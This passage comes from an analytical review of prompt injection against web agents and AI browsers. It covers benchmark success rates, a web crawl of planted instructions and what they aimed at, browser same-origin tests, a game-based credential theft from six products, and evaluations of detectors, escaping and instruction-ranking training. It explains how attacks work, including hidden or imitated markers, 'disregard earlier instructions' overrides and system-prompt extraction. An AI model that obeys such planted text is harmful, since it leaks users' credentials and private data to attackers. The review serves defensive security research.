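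More recent models have much lower rates. The security company Gray Swan measures how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI news site The Decoder reports Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark as 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5. The two companies may have used different attacks and safeguards, so the figures are more reliable for comparing models from one company than for ranking the companies.

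OpenAI's figures cover coding, computer use and the use of other tools as well as web browsing. The attackers' goals included stealing data, destroying data and making unauthorised payments, and the published rate combines them. The attacks came from contests held earlier in 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so an attacker who developed new ones specifically for that model might succeed more often.

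In Anthropic's separate results for browsers, one attack in 148 succeeded against Mythos Preview without safeguards, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, and none succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder. If those 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, but a real attacker would look for the weakest case instead of a typical one.

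The same summary of Anthropic's card reports attack success rates of up to 75.6% for Google's models after 100 attempts on the ART benchmark, the highest among the 14 models compared. The comparison was published by a competitor, isn't limited to browsers, and predates the latest models.

OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. The success rate of GPT-Red's attacks through outside content fell from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, a hundred independent attempts would have a 19% chance of at least one success. Because OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, the Gray Swan test is the better check on how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

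TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks. StakeBench found the opposite pattern, where direct attacks succeeded more often than those on web pages, but the two tests define a direct attack differently. In OpenAI's test, a user tries to override the operator's instructions, while in StakeBench, the attacker's text becomes part of the user's request, which the agent is meant to follow.

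In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent on a browsing task found a simulated message board with instructions to behave improperly, for example by disclosing private information. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke improper behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. The published rates don't separate disclosure from other improper behaviour.

The figures above don't describe the companies' latest systems. Anthropic has since published a card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November.

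### When a stronger attack does worse

A more forceful instruction doesn't always work better. Telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, the bluntest technique in TRAP, succeeded in only 15% of trials. Role-play and storytelling succeeded in 20%, and the other three techniques in 30% or 31%. Developers have long known about the blunt technique, so models may have learned to recognise it. Wu and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why SeeAct took unsafe actions just as often without an injected instruction as with one.

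An elaborate attack can also fail because its extra steps give the agent more opportunities to get stuck. In 639 of the 3,780 TRAP trials, the agent met the planted text and then used up its limit of 35 steps. Korgul and colleagues interpret this as the agent looping without finishing the task. An attacker who wants data gains nothing from such a run, but the user's task is still left unfinished.

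Johnson and colleagues found that their optimised attacks failed more often when the user's instruction had only one obvious action, such as clicking a particular logo. The model was probably so likely to choose that action that the planted text couldn't change its choice. Other attacks failed because the model began by explaining its reasoning instead of producing the attacker's chosen action.

An attack that works on one model may not work on another, especially if it uses optimised text. Johnson and colleagues tried their texts on Llama 2 and a Mistral model without success. When Xu and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash with attacks that had worked on GPT-4V, 18% succeeded on average. The success rate was 60% on medical websites but no more than 8% on sites about finance, housing or cooking.

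The plainly worded attacks in TRAP transferred between models much better. On average, 82.5% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on each of the other models. Only 26% of the attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5, though this was still twice GPT-5's overall rate of 13%. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop attacks on the most resistant model and expect them to work on weaker ones. Their evidence supports this for ordinary persuasive text, which draws on abilities the models share, but text optimised for a single model may depend on peculiarities that other models lack.

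## Observations of the live web and of released AI browsers

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the attacks themselves and tested them on copies of websites. Other researchers have searched the public web for instructions that strangers have planted, or tested AI browsers that anyone can install.

### How common planted instructions are

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, from 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They collected phrases typical of prompt injection from earlier research and varied the wording to produce 3,963 search phrases. These matched 27,860 passages, many of them in tutorials or articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped similar matches, opened representative pages in a browser and judged the remaining cases one by one. They confirmed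 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

That is about eight pages per million, so an agent visiting pages at random would rarely encounter one. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular sites, although job boards and shops in that group had elevated rates.

The true number is higher, because the search could find only wording that resembled the phrases it looked for. It would have missed instructions inside images and many in languages other than English. Common Crawl also has little content that requires a login, though agents often work with such content, and a hostile site can show a crawler a harmless page.

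A crawl also can't record what an agent did after reading a page, so an archived page doesn't show whether an agent sent its system prompt to an attacker.

### What the instructions sought

To study what the instructions were meant to do, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387. They searched these services specifically for injections, so the additions don't affect the estimate of how common injections are.

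| Apparent aim | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 57.8% |
| Protect content or personal information from reuse | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 20.1% |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promote a page, product or person | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Obtain a system prompt or secrets | 13 | 0.08% |

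The shares add up to more than 100% because some instructions had several aims. Of the 13 that sought data, nine asked for the system prompt and four for secrets such as API keys.

Some of these 13 would have given an attacker little even if an agent had obeyed them. One published example tells the model to reveal its system prompt but gives no destination, so the prompt would probably appear only in the user's chat. Two others include an email address, which is useful only if the agent can send email.

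The 13 instructions also don't account for every page that could obtain private data. For example, the over-inclusive forms in GapLeak contain no instruction that a phrase search could match.

Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after searching several editions of Common Crawl, sorting the matches with its Gemini model and checking the results by hand. It found a small number of injections aimed at stealing data, and the example it published appears to be a website author's experiment. The number of injections that Google classed as malicious, including attempts to delete files, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the number may have been very small to begin with.

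Security companies that search for hostile pages have found more determined attackers. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, lists leaking system prompts and sensitive information among the aims of injections on live websites. The most elaborate attack it describes was meant to make an automated reviewer approve a fraudulent advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real reviewing system.

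Attackers can also draw agents to their pages, so the average rate across the web is a poor guide to exposure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler found two campaigns, a payment scam and an impersonation of a cryptocurrency service, that first pushed their sites up the search rankings.

### Where the instructions were

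Khodayari and colleagues report that about 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers don't display, mostly HTTP headers. They describe all of these places as HTML, but HTTP headers aren't part of the HTML.

| Location | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| Ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 30% |
| Structured data, mostly for search engines | 1,996 | 13% |
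| Comments in the source | 675 | 4% |
| Page metadata and titles | 221 | 1% |

About half of these instructions were in headers, which web agents don't usually receive as page input, so they would probably never reach a typical web agent. They could still reach a crawler that processes the server's whole response. In Common Crawl alone, 45% of the instructions were in headers.

In January 2026, the researchers opened the pages that had instructions in ordinary elements. By then, 1,583 of the 4,608 instructions had disappeared and 86 were on pages that wouldn't load. Of the remaining 2,939, only 236 were visible to a person. The page's styling or layout hid the others.

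The paper doesn't mention any instructions in ARIA labels. Attacks through labels, such as those in the EIA and AdvAgent experiments, may still be rare outside the laboratory. This method could also miss them, because an instruction written to look like ordinary guidance on a form might not contain any of the search phrases.

### Trials with real instructions

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models follow the instructions they had found. They removed duplicates, picked 100 instructions at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Every model received every page in four forms, which made 5,200 trials. The researchers read each answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of the request.

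| Form of the page | Followed the instruction | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The models followed the instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for the three smallest models reading plain text. Larger models followed between 2.4% and 3.4% of the instructions in plain text and very few in the other forms.

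Khodayari and colleagues suggest that structure helps because it shows the model where an instruction came from. HTML shows when a sentence is inside a comment or an invisible element, whereas in plain text the same sentence looks like part of the article. Page format made almost no difference in TRAP, but its planted text was visible, so the structure would not have given the model this clue.

The researchers caution that many of the rates are low because trials failed rather than because models resisted, as some pages were too long for some models to read. Excluding the failed trials raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below the 3.9% for plain text. The snapshot gives a cleaner comparison because few of its trials failed.

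The models also may not have received every instruction, because extracting plain text normally removes headers and comments, and a snapshot of the displayed page can omit hidden elements. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 instructions remained in each form. If many were lost from the plain text, the models followed more than 3.9% of the instructions they received.

In six trials, the model noticed an injected instruction and followed it anyway. In one of these, it warned about the page and still produced the requested output. The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, flagged the injection in 25% of trials, compared with 5% for the smallest models.

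### Why the rates are so low

These rates are far below the rates in laboratory attacks, such as the 25% average in TRAP, probably mainly because few of the writers designed their instructions for the agents that might read them. Most wanted to annoy or repel crawlers, and 54 templates account for 95% of the collection. An attacker in a laboratory can choose the wording and position to suit the user's task, and can often revise the attack after a failure.

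About 99% of the instructions tried to replace the model's task outright, often telling it to disregard earlier instructions. This approach was the least effective in TRAP. Some instructions demanded actions that a model writing a summary can't take, such as deleting files.

The choice of task alone doesn't explain the gap. Verma and Yadav also asked models to summarise pages, and their hidden instructions worked much more often. They wrote those instructions specifically to alter summaries. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is only approximate.

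For these reasons, the 1.6% rate measures the danger from instructions already on the web in late 2025 and doesn't indicate how often a determined attacker would succeed. It also isn't a rate of leakage, because the researchers counted any change of task as a success and the models had no tools for sending data.

### Whether one site can reach another's data

Browsers have long used the same-origin policy, which prevents a page from one origin (roughly, a single site) from reading a page from another. If a user has a bank's website and a hostile site open together, the hostile site can't read the account balance. An AI browser can weaken this protection because its agent may read both pages and can type information from one into the other.

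In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven AI browsers and browser extensions in January and February 2026. They built pages about a fictional person, Alice, each naming different animals she liked. One page named cats and embedded another page, which named horses, in a frame. If the agent answered that Alice liked horses, it had read the frame.

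| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Reads hidden page elements | Reads a password shown as dots | Types text when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | No | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
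| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | Yes | No | With permission |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |

To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that can read another site's content, can send it somewhere and will follow the hostile page's instructions. The browsers in the first four rows of the table meet the first two conditions. Edge could read other tabs freely but couldn't type anything into a page, which removed one obvious way to send data out.

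A "no" in the table can mean either that the software prevented an action or that the model declined it. Firefox's limits came from the software, which gave the model only the text of the main page after the user clicked a button. For most of the other products, Roesner and Kohlbrenner couldn't tell which was the cause. The difference matters because a more persuasive page might overcome a model's refusal, but it can't give the model text that the software never sends.

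Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft only on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode. Their page contained a frame from a different site. The agent summarised the page, including the frame's text, and typed the summary into a form that automatically submitted it to the attacker's server. In a second version of the attack, a frame obtained text from the page around it. This is the more realistic threat, because sites with private data often block other sites from loading them in a frame, while many ordinary pages carry advertisements in frames.

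The researchers inferred the danger of Gemini, Claude and Comet from what the agents could do. All three declined to follow a simple instruction on a test page, even when the user had asked them to do whatever the page specified. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside a page, and the researchers used this to make it alter one site on instructions from another. It did so only after the user had confirmed the action, so the test did not show that an attacker could make it do this.

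Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe the injection in their Atlas test as simplified, and OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. The test is good evidence that Atlas could carry data between sites, but weaker evidence of how easily a stranger's page could make it do so. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings. Anthropic, Perplexity and the makers of Firefox had not replied by publication.

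Chat history can also carry information between sites without any injection. Near the end of the tests, the researchers asked Comet which animals Alice liked, and it listed seven from earlier conversations and pages. An agent that later fills in a form could enter such details if it treats them as relevant.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest isolating agents by origin, among other changes to browser design. They advise people to avoid AI browsers altogether until they are more secure.

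### The LayerX test

In June 2026, the security company LayerX reported that a web page had obtained login credentials from all six AI browsers and extensions it tested. The user asked the agent to solve a puzzle on the page. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, which LayerX says led the agents to treat everything that followed as part of a game. The last step sent the agent to the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The agent copied credentials from a test file there and gave them to the attacker's page.

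| Product | Date of LayerX's report to the company | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed without action |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Attempted fix failed |

No later fix for the other five products appears to be public. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the same account of the companies' responses, but attributes it to LayerX and includes no replies from the companies.

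The result deserves some caution because LayerX has a commercial interest in the subject, and its report doesn't state how many times it tried each product or which models the products used. One success with each product would support the claim about "all six", so the claim doesn't imply a 100% success rate. LayerX also reported its findings to the companies five to eight months before publishing them, and the products may have changed in that time.

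LayerX attributes the leaks to the fictional setting. The user's request to play the game probably also contributed, because it made fetching the text look like part of the task. Attacks in StakeBench similarly worked best when the attacker's goal was close to the user's. LayerX doesn't report a comparison without the puzzle, so the game's effect is unknown.

The test also shows that separate tabs don't fully prevent an agent from moving data between sites. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Comet and Atlas in Agent Mode couldn't read a second tab from another site, but both products carried credentials between sites in the LayerX test. An agent that can visit one page, keep its text in context and type it into the next doesn't need both pages open at once.

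### Other demonstrations, and the missing system prompt

Security researchers have shown several other ways to redirect released AI browsers. According to SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack*, researchers at Brave, whose browser competes with Comet, hid an instruction in a Reddit comment, and Comet followed it when a user asked for a summary of the page. The attacker needed only the ability to post a comment.

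Another technique, called HashJack, puts the instruction in the address of the link that the user opens, so the page itself can be legitimate. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that AI browsers added this part of the address to their context as though it belonged to the page. The researchers listed six possible uses, including data theft and credential theft. Such demonstrations show that an attack is possible in a particular version of a product, but not how often criminals use it or how many users have lost data.

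None of these field studies or product tests documents a released AI browser disclosing its system prompt because of a web page. The crawl found nine instructions to disclose one, but neither LayerX nor Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried to obtain one. A real leak could also go unnoticed, since the user might see nothing unusual and the attacker would have no reason to report it.

People have published many system prompts from commercial products, but these are a different kind of evidence. Zheng and colleagues, for example, obtained Claude Code's prompt by asking for it as users. The closest case involving page content is the prompt leak from Browser Use and Agent-E in *Context manipulation attacks*, but the researchers had planted the page text themselves.

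## Trials of defences that screen pages or warn the model

Before a web page reaches the model, the agent's harness can remove or rewrite parts of the markup, scan the rest for injected instructions, and label the content as untrusted. Developers can also train the model to disregard instructions in such content.

### Removing or escaping markup

To remove hidden text, a harness has to work out what a person looking at the page can't see. Comments are easy to find in the source, but text hidden by styling is harder, because the browser has to lay out the page before the harness can tell that a passage is transparent or off-screen. Removing hidden text could be worthwhile against the injections already on the web, since people can't see most of those that Khodayari and colleagues found in ordinary page elements, but it wouldn't stop visible injections, such as those in TRAP.

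ARIA labels are difficult to screen because they are hidden text that the agent needs. Without them, an agent on the gift card page would see six buttons named "Buy", and a button that shows only a magnifying glass might have no name. No published trial appears to have measured how many tasks agents fail when a harness strips the labels. A harness could instead keep only the elements that seem relevant to the task, but this kind of filter made little difference when Wu and colleagues tested it in Agent-E.

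Escaping keeps the text but replaces certain characters with codes, so that software treats them as plain text. Web developers escape customer reviews, for example, so that a reviewer can't add a working script to the page. Some developers also build prompts with web page software that inserts outside material into a fixed template. Handlebars, a popular program of this kind, escapes that material by default.

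In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) tested whether this default protects a language model. The attacks imitated the markers that separate the operator's text from other text in a prompt. HTML escaping rewrites the angle brackets that some prompt formats use in these markers, but it leaves the punctuation used in other formats unchanged, so imitations of those markers reach the model intact.

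Rashidi ran 5,760 trials with four models, 16 scenarios and seven types of attack, including one without markers. In the first experiment, the planted text was an instruction to drop the task and output a set word. Escaping reduced the attacks' success rate from 68% to 54% with GPT-4o mini and from 97% to 91% with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The second experiment is closer to a system-prompt leak. The system instruction contained a secret code and told the model never to reveal it, and the planted text asked for the code.

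| Model | Code disclosed, no escaping | Code disclosed, with escaping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Each rate comes from 336 trials, but every prompt ran three times with nearly the same result, so the effective sample size is smaller than 336.

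The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo show why the average effect is small. In the three formats built entirely from angle brackets, escaping reduced disclosure by 4, 8 and 15 percentage points. In two formats that use other punctuation, it had no effect because the escaped and unescaped attacks were identical. The attack with no markers succeeded in 35% of trials with or without escaping. Ordinary sentences contain few characters that escaping changes, so escaping offers little protection against requests written in plain language.

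Rashidi sent the markers to the models as ordinary text. Some locally run systems convert the same characters into real control signals, and escaping them might matter more there. Rashidi also counted any reply containing the code as a disclosure.

### How the detectors work

A detector has to distinguish instructions aimed at the agent from the many instructions that pages legitimately give people, such as a request to enter a postcode. Because the two can look alike, it can miss attacks or flag harmless pages.

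Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, trained the BrowseSafe detector on HTML pages. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) and *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describe smaller models trained to read a screenshot together with simplified page text. Both models run while the agent chooses its next action, so they add no delay if they finish before the agent does.

*WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prompts GPT-4o instead of training a model. The software picks out the parts of a page that attackers tend to use, such as forms, pop-ups and comments. GPT-4o then checks whether each part fits the rest of the page, for instance whether a form field duplicates another.

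| Detector | Training examples | False positives | Time per check | Attacks included prompt disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 11,039 | About 1.7% of pages | Under 1 second | Yes |
| WebSentinel | None | About 0.7% of pages | Not given in seconds | No |
| WebAgentGuard (8 billion parameters) | 5,375 | 13.1% of steps | 3.2 or 10.0 seconds | No |
| WARD (2 billion parameters) | 177,585, plus later rounds | 0.25% of steps | 2.4 seconds | No |

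BrowseSafe detected 84.1% of the attacks in its developers' own test. They chose a setting meant to give a 1% false-positive rate, but their published scores imply a rate of about 1.7% on the test pages. The test covers eleven types of attack, including attempts to obtain the system prompt. More than 20 detectors averaged 85.0% accuracy on this type, among the highest averages of the eleven, so other injections may be harder to detect than a direct request for the system prompt.

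Chen, Cao and colleagues found that WebAgentGuard took 3.2 seconds, less than any of the agents they timed. In the WARD trials it took 10.0 seconds on ordinary web tasks, while an agent using GPT-4o took 4.8 seconds to choose an action. In its own test, WebAgentGuard flagged none of the 500 clean pages generated by GPT-5, but it flagged 13.1% of steps when the GPT-4o agent worked through a standard set of harmless tasks. Cao and colleagues estimate that these false alarms reduced the agent's performance by 7.9%, compared with 0.25% for WARD.

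### Hidden text that the detector may not receive

WebAgentGuard deletes the attributes of HTML tags before its detector reads the page, on the grounds that agents don't perceive them directly. WARD keeps the text and tag names. Neither detector therefore appears to receive ARIA labels, which are attributes, although an agent that reads the accessibility tree does.

This weakness comes from how the developers prepared the input, and hidden text isn't necessarily hard to detect. BrowseSafe reads the full HTML, and its developers hid some test attacks in attributes and comments. The detectors they compared found these more easily than attacks worked into visible text. But a detector can't treat the hiding itself as evidence of an attack, because legitimate pages also contain hidden text for accessibility. When the researchers added three harmless features resembling attacks to a page, average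 accuracy fell from 90.2% to 81.2%.

Chen and colleagues included accessibility trees in more recent tests. Their BrowseSafe++ collection has equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, so the recall figures below are calculated from the accuracy and false-positive rates they published. BrowseSafe-Guard is a small detector that they trained on part of the collection.

| Detector | HTML: recall | HTML: false positives | Accessibility tree: recall | Accessibility tree: false positives |
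|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 92% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 96% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 77% | 4.8% |

BrowseSafe-Guard did worse on accessibility trees than on HTML, with about four times as many false positives. GPT-6 Astra found nearly all the attacks but also flagged about one in seven clean pages. The collection excludes instructions that exist only in a label, so these figures don't cover them.

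### The same attacks in different trials

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 12 detection methods on attacks from six earlier studies. They didn't include BrowseSafe, WebSentinel, WebAgentGuard or WARD, but other researchers have tested all four on attacks from the same studies. Among these attack sets, EIA adds form elements to pages, VPI uses pop-ups, emails and messages, Pop-up uses only pop-ups, and WASP uses posts on Reddit and GitLab.

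| Detector | Source of the result | EIA recall | VPI recall | Pop-up recall | WASP recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | WebSentinel paper | 26% | 90% | 13% | 93% |
| BrowseSafe | WARD paper | 95% | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| WebSentinel | WebSentinel paper | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| WebAgentGuard (8 billion) | WARD paper | 85% | 78% | 76% | 58% |
| WARD (2 billion) | WARD paper | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

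The two rows for BrowseSafe differ widely. On EIA pages, it is nearly useless in one paper and very good in the other. The Pop-up scores differ because the attacks in the WARD trials appeared only in the screenshots, which BrowseSafe can't read. The gaps on EIA and VPI may come from how each team converted the pages to text and which pages it selected. Small differences in preparation could change the other detectors' scores as well. The highest scores in the table come from the teams that built those detectors.

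Liu and colleagues found that detectors depend heavily on explicit instructions. Three of their text detectors flagged between 92% and 100% of the EIA passages that contained an explicit instruction, but none of their text detectors flagged any of the 186 passages without one.

WebSentinel's results suggest that comparing a field with the rest of the page helps detect EIA pages. When Wang, Liu and colleagues hid the rest of the page from GPT-4o, the share of EIA pages it missed rose from 1.2% to 49.7%, and false positives on a set of ordinary pages rose from 1.3% to 54.8%. A second email field looks suspicious only when compared with the first. The over-inclusive forms in GapLeak would be harder to catch this way, because each field is for a different piece of information.

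WebSentinel first trims scripts, menus and other parts of the page that seem irrelevant, so that it has less text to process. Without trimming, it processed 11 times as much text and took 6.3 times as long, with almost the same recall. The agent still receives the full page, so it doesn't lose any labels.

### New attacks and attackers who adapt

Detectors usually do best on attacks like those in their training data. BrowseSafe measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. Its detector scored 0.905 in the standard test and 0.935 on websites absent from its training data, but 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack and 0.788 on attacks in unfamiliar parts of the page. In WAInjectBench, a simple text detector trained on WASP caught 90% of other WASP attacks but none from any other study.

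WARD's developers tried to prepare it for changing attacks by repeatedly generating attacks that it missed and training it on them. In tests after this training, an automated attacker allowed up to ten attempts per case got past the 2-billion-parameter version in 3% of cases and the 0.8-billion-parameter version in 6%. The websites were new to WARD, but the software that generated the attacks was the same as in training. In a separate test with different software and text-only tasks, attacks also succeeded about 3% of the time on average.

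Wang, Liu and colleagues tested WebSentinel against an attacker that had up to 20 rounds to improve its text. The attacker's success rate fell from 64% without the detector to 6% with it. But Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* that attackers who knew how a defence worked succeeded about 92% of the time on average across 21 combinations of defence and agent type. The low rates for WARD and WebSentinel are therefore better evidence about the attackers their developers tried than about attackers in general.

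Attackers can also target the detector, since it reads the same page as the agent. WebAgentGuard withstood such attacks in its own developers' test. In the WARD trials, different text aimed at the detector cut the recall of WebAgentGuard's larger version on WARD's test pages from 85% to as little as 23%. WARD's recall in those trials was 100%, after its developers had trained it on 10,500 examples of such text.

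### False alarms when attacks are rare

Researchers often test detectors on roughly equal numbers of attacked and clean pages. Attacks are rare on the web, so even a detector with a small false-positive rate raises many more false alarms than correct ones.

Suppose one page in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Among a million pages, 100 are malicious and the detector finds 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean pages, or about 10,000, which is roughly 100 false alarms for each malicious page it finds.

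The general formula for the chance that a flagged page is malicious is

P(malicious | alarm) = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

where r is the recall, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of pages that are malicious. In the example, the chance is about 0.9%. Raising recall to 100% would barely change it, because nearly all the alarms come from clean pages.

If about eight pages per million are malicious, as Khodayari and colleagues found, there would be some 1,300 false alarms for each true one. For an agent that meets attacks more often, with one page in 100 malicious, true and false alarms would be about equally common.

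Data from a working product show a similar problem. To build BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues started with about 1.09 million pages that a browser agent had read and a classifier or a search for suspicious phrases had flagged. Three language models then judged whether each page contained a real injection, and the researchers kept 5.3% of the pages. The phrase search supplied nearly half of the original collection, so the classifier may have been more accurate than this figure suggests. But even if all the confirmed pages had come from the classifier, the models would have rejected roughly nine in ten of the pages it flagged.

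False alarms also add up within a page or a task. Liu and colleagues estimate that a combination of detectors that wrongly flags 2.48% of comments and similar passages would wrongly flag 15.5% of pages, because their pages averaged nearly seven such passages. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about one in ten harmless tasks that involve ten pages.

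If a detector like the one in the example blocked pages automatically, it would stop about 100 legitimate visits for every malicious one. Asking the user about each alarm avoids stopping the task, but a user who keeps approving harmless pages may approve the malicious one too. The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be genuine. Measuring a rate that low requires tens of thousands of clean pages, and WebSentinel's test had 1,252.

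A milder response can make frequent alarms more tolerable. BrowseSafe replaces the content of a flagged page with a short notice so that the agent can try another route. Its developers also suggest sending uncertain cases to a slower, more capable model. If that second check had the same 95% recall and 1% false-positive rate, and its errors were independent of the first check's, the example would have about one false alarm for each true one. The real improvement would probably be smaller, since a page that confuses one detector may well confuse another.

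### Marking page content as untrusted

Marking leaves a page's text in the model's context but labels it as coming from outside. The harness can label all the text on any page it fetches, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. In spotlighting, for example, developers surround outside text with special markers or encode it in a recognisable way. The model then has to detect the marks and work out what they imply for each sentence.

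An attacker can try to imitate the marks, as in Rashidi's experiments. With GPT-4o mini and no escaping, an instruction without imitation marks succeeded in 88% of trials, while imitations succeeded in 15% to 100% across formats. The surrounding prompt also changed with the format, so the marks may not account for all of the variation.

The model may also read a mark correctly and still follow the instruction. The detector studies didn't test marking, but they did test a related defence, a warning in the system prompt. The WebAgentGuard and WARD papers report largely the same results, which in the WARD paper cover five kinds of site:

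| Agent | Average attack success, no warning | Average attack success, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 33.7% | 33.0% |
| Browser Use with Gemini 2.0 Pro | 77.0% | 75.0% |

The average for Claude combines opposite effects. Success fell from 16.7% to 5.6% on the copy of the BBC's site but rose from 31.7% to 42.2% on the copy of Amazon. Earlier trials also had mixed results, as warnings failed in the EIA experiment but helped in *Context manipulation attacks*. These results are only indirect evidence about marking, because a warning tells the model to be careful with pages in general and doesn't show where the page's text begins and ends.

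Even with a perfectly reliable mark on untrusted text, the agent would still have to decide which instructions in that text it needs to follow for the user's task, such as a checkout page's request for an email address.

### Training the model to rank instructions

To help the model decide which instructions to follow, developers train it on examples in which instructions from different sources conflict, and reward it for following the higher-ranked source. The operator's instructions usually rank first, the user's second, and text from tools and web pages last. A related method, StruQ, puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the model to obey only the instruction channel.

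The model has to determine who wrote a passage and whether following it would conflict with a higher-ranking instruction. It can get the author wrong if page text sounds like the operator. It may also detect no conflict, as when a shop's form includes fields for more information than the user meant to share.

Measuring the effect of this training requires comparing the same model with and without it. The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for successive models don't allow this comparison, because the models also differ in size, general ability and other training. According to *BrowseSafe*, both companies also use other safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, trained GPT-5 to ignore injections in web pages and also blocked live connections after certain actions. Chen, Cao and colleagues describe earlier attempts to train agents against injections as largely ineffective, with attack success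 rates above 80% in many cases. The trained agents were still vulnerable, but these rates don't show how much the training helped.

The detector studies do compare the same models before and after training, though for the easier job of recognising an attack:

| Original model | Resulting detector | Test | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | WebAgentGuard | VPI | 42% | 88% |
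| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | WARD | VPI | 64% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | WARD | EIA | 83% | 100% |

The extra rounds of training against an adaptive attacker also reduced how often the attacker got past the 2-billion-parameter version of WARD, from 22% of cases to 3%. Training can therefore make a small model much better at recognising injections similar to those it was trained on.

Chen and colleagues tested 15 models on BrowseSafe++, both as detectors and as agents. Some recognised an injection when asked about it but followed the same injection during a task. Training an agent only to identify attacks might therefore not stop it from following them while it works.

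The training also depends on the harness to mark the rank of each piece of text. In Rashidi's experiments, the secret, the operator's rules and the attacker's text all arrived in a single user message, so the only signs of rank were markers that the attacker could imitate. GPT-4.1 mini disclosed the secret about as often as the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed it in none of 672 trials, so a model can sometimes resist even without a reliable sign of who wrote what.

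## Trials of defences that limit what an agent holds and sends

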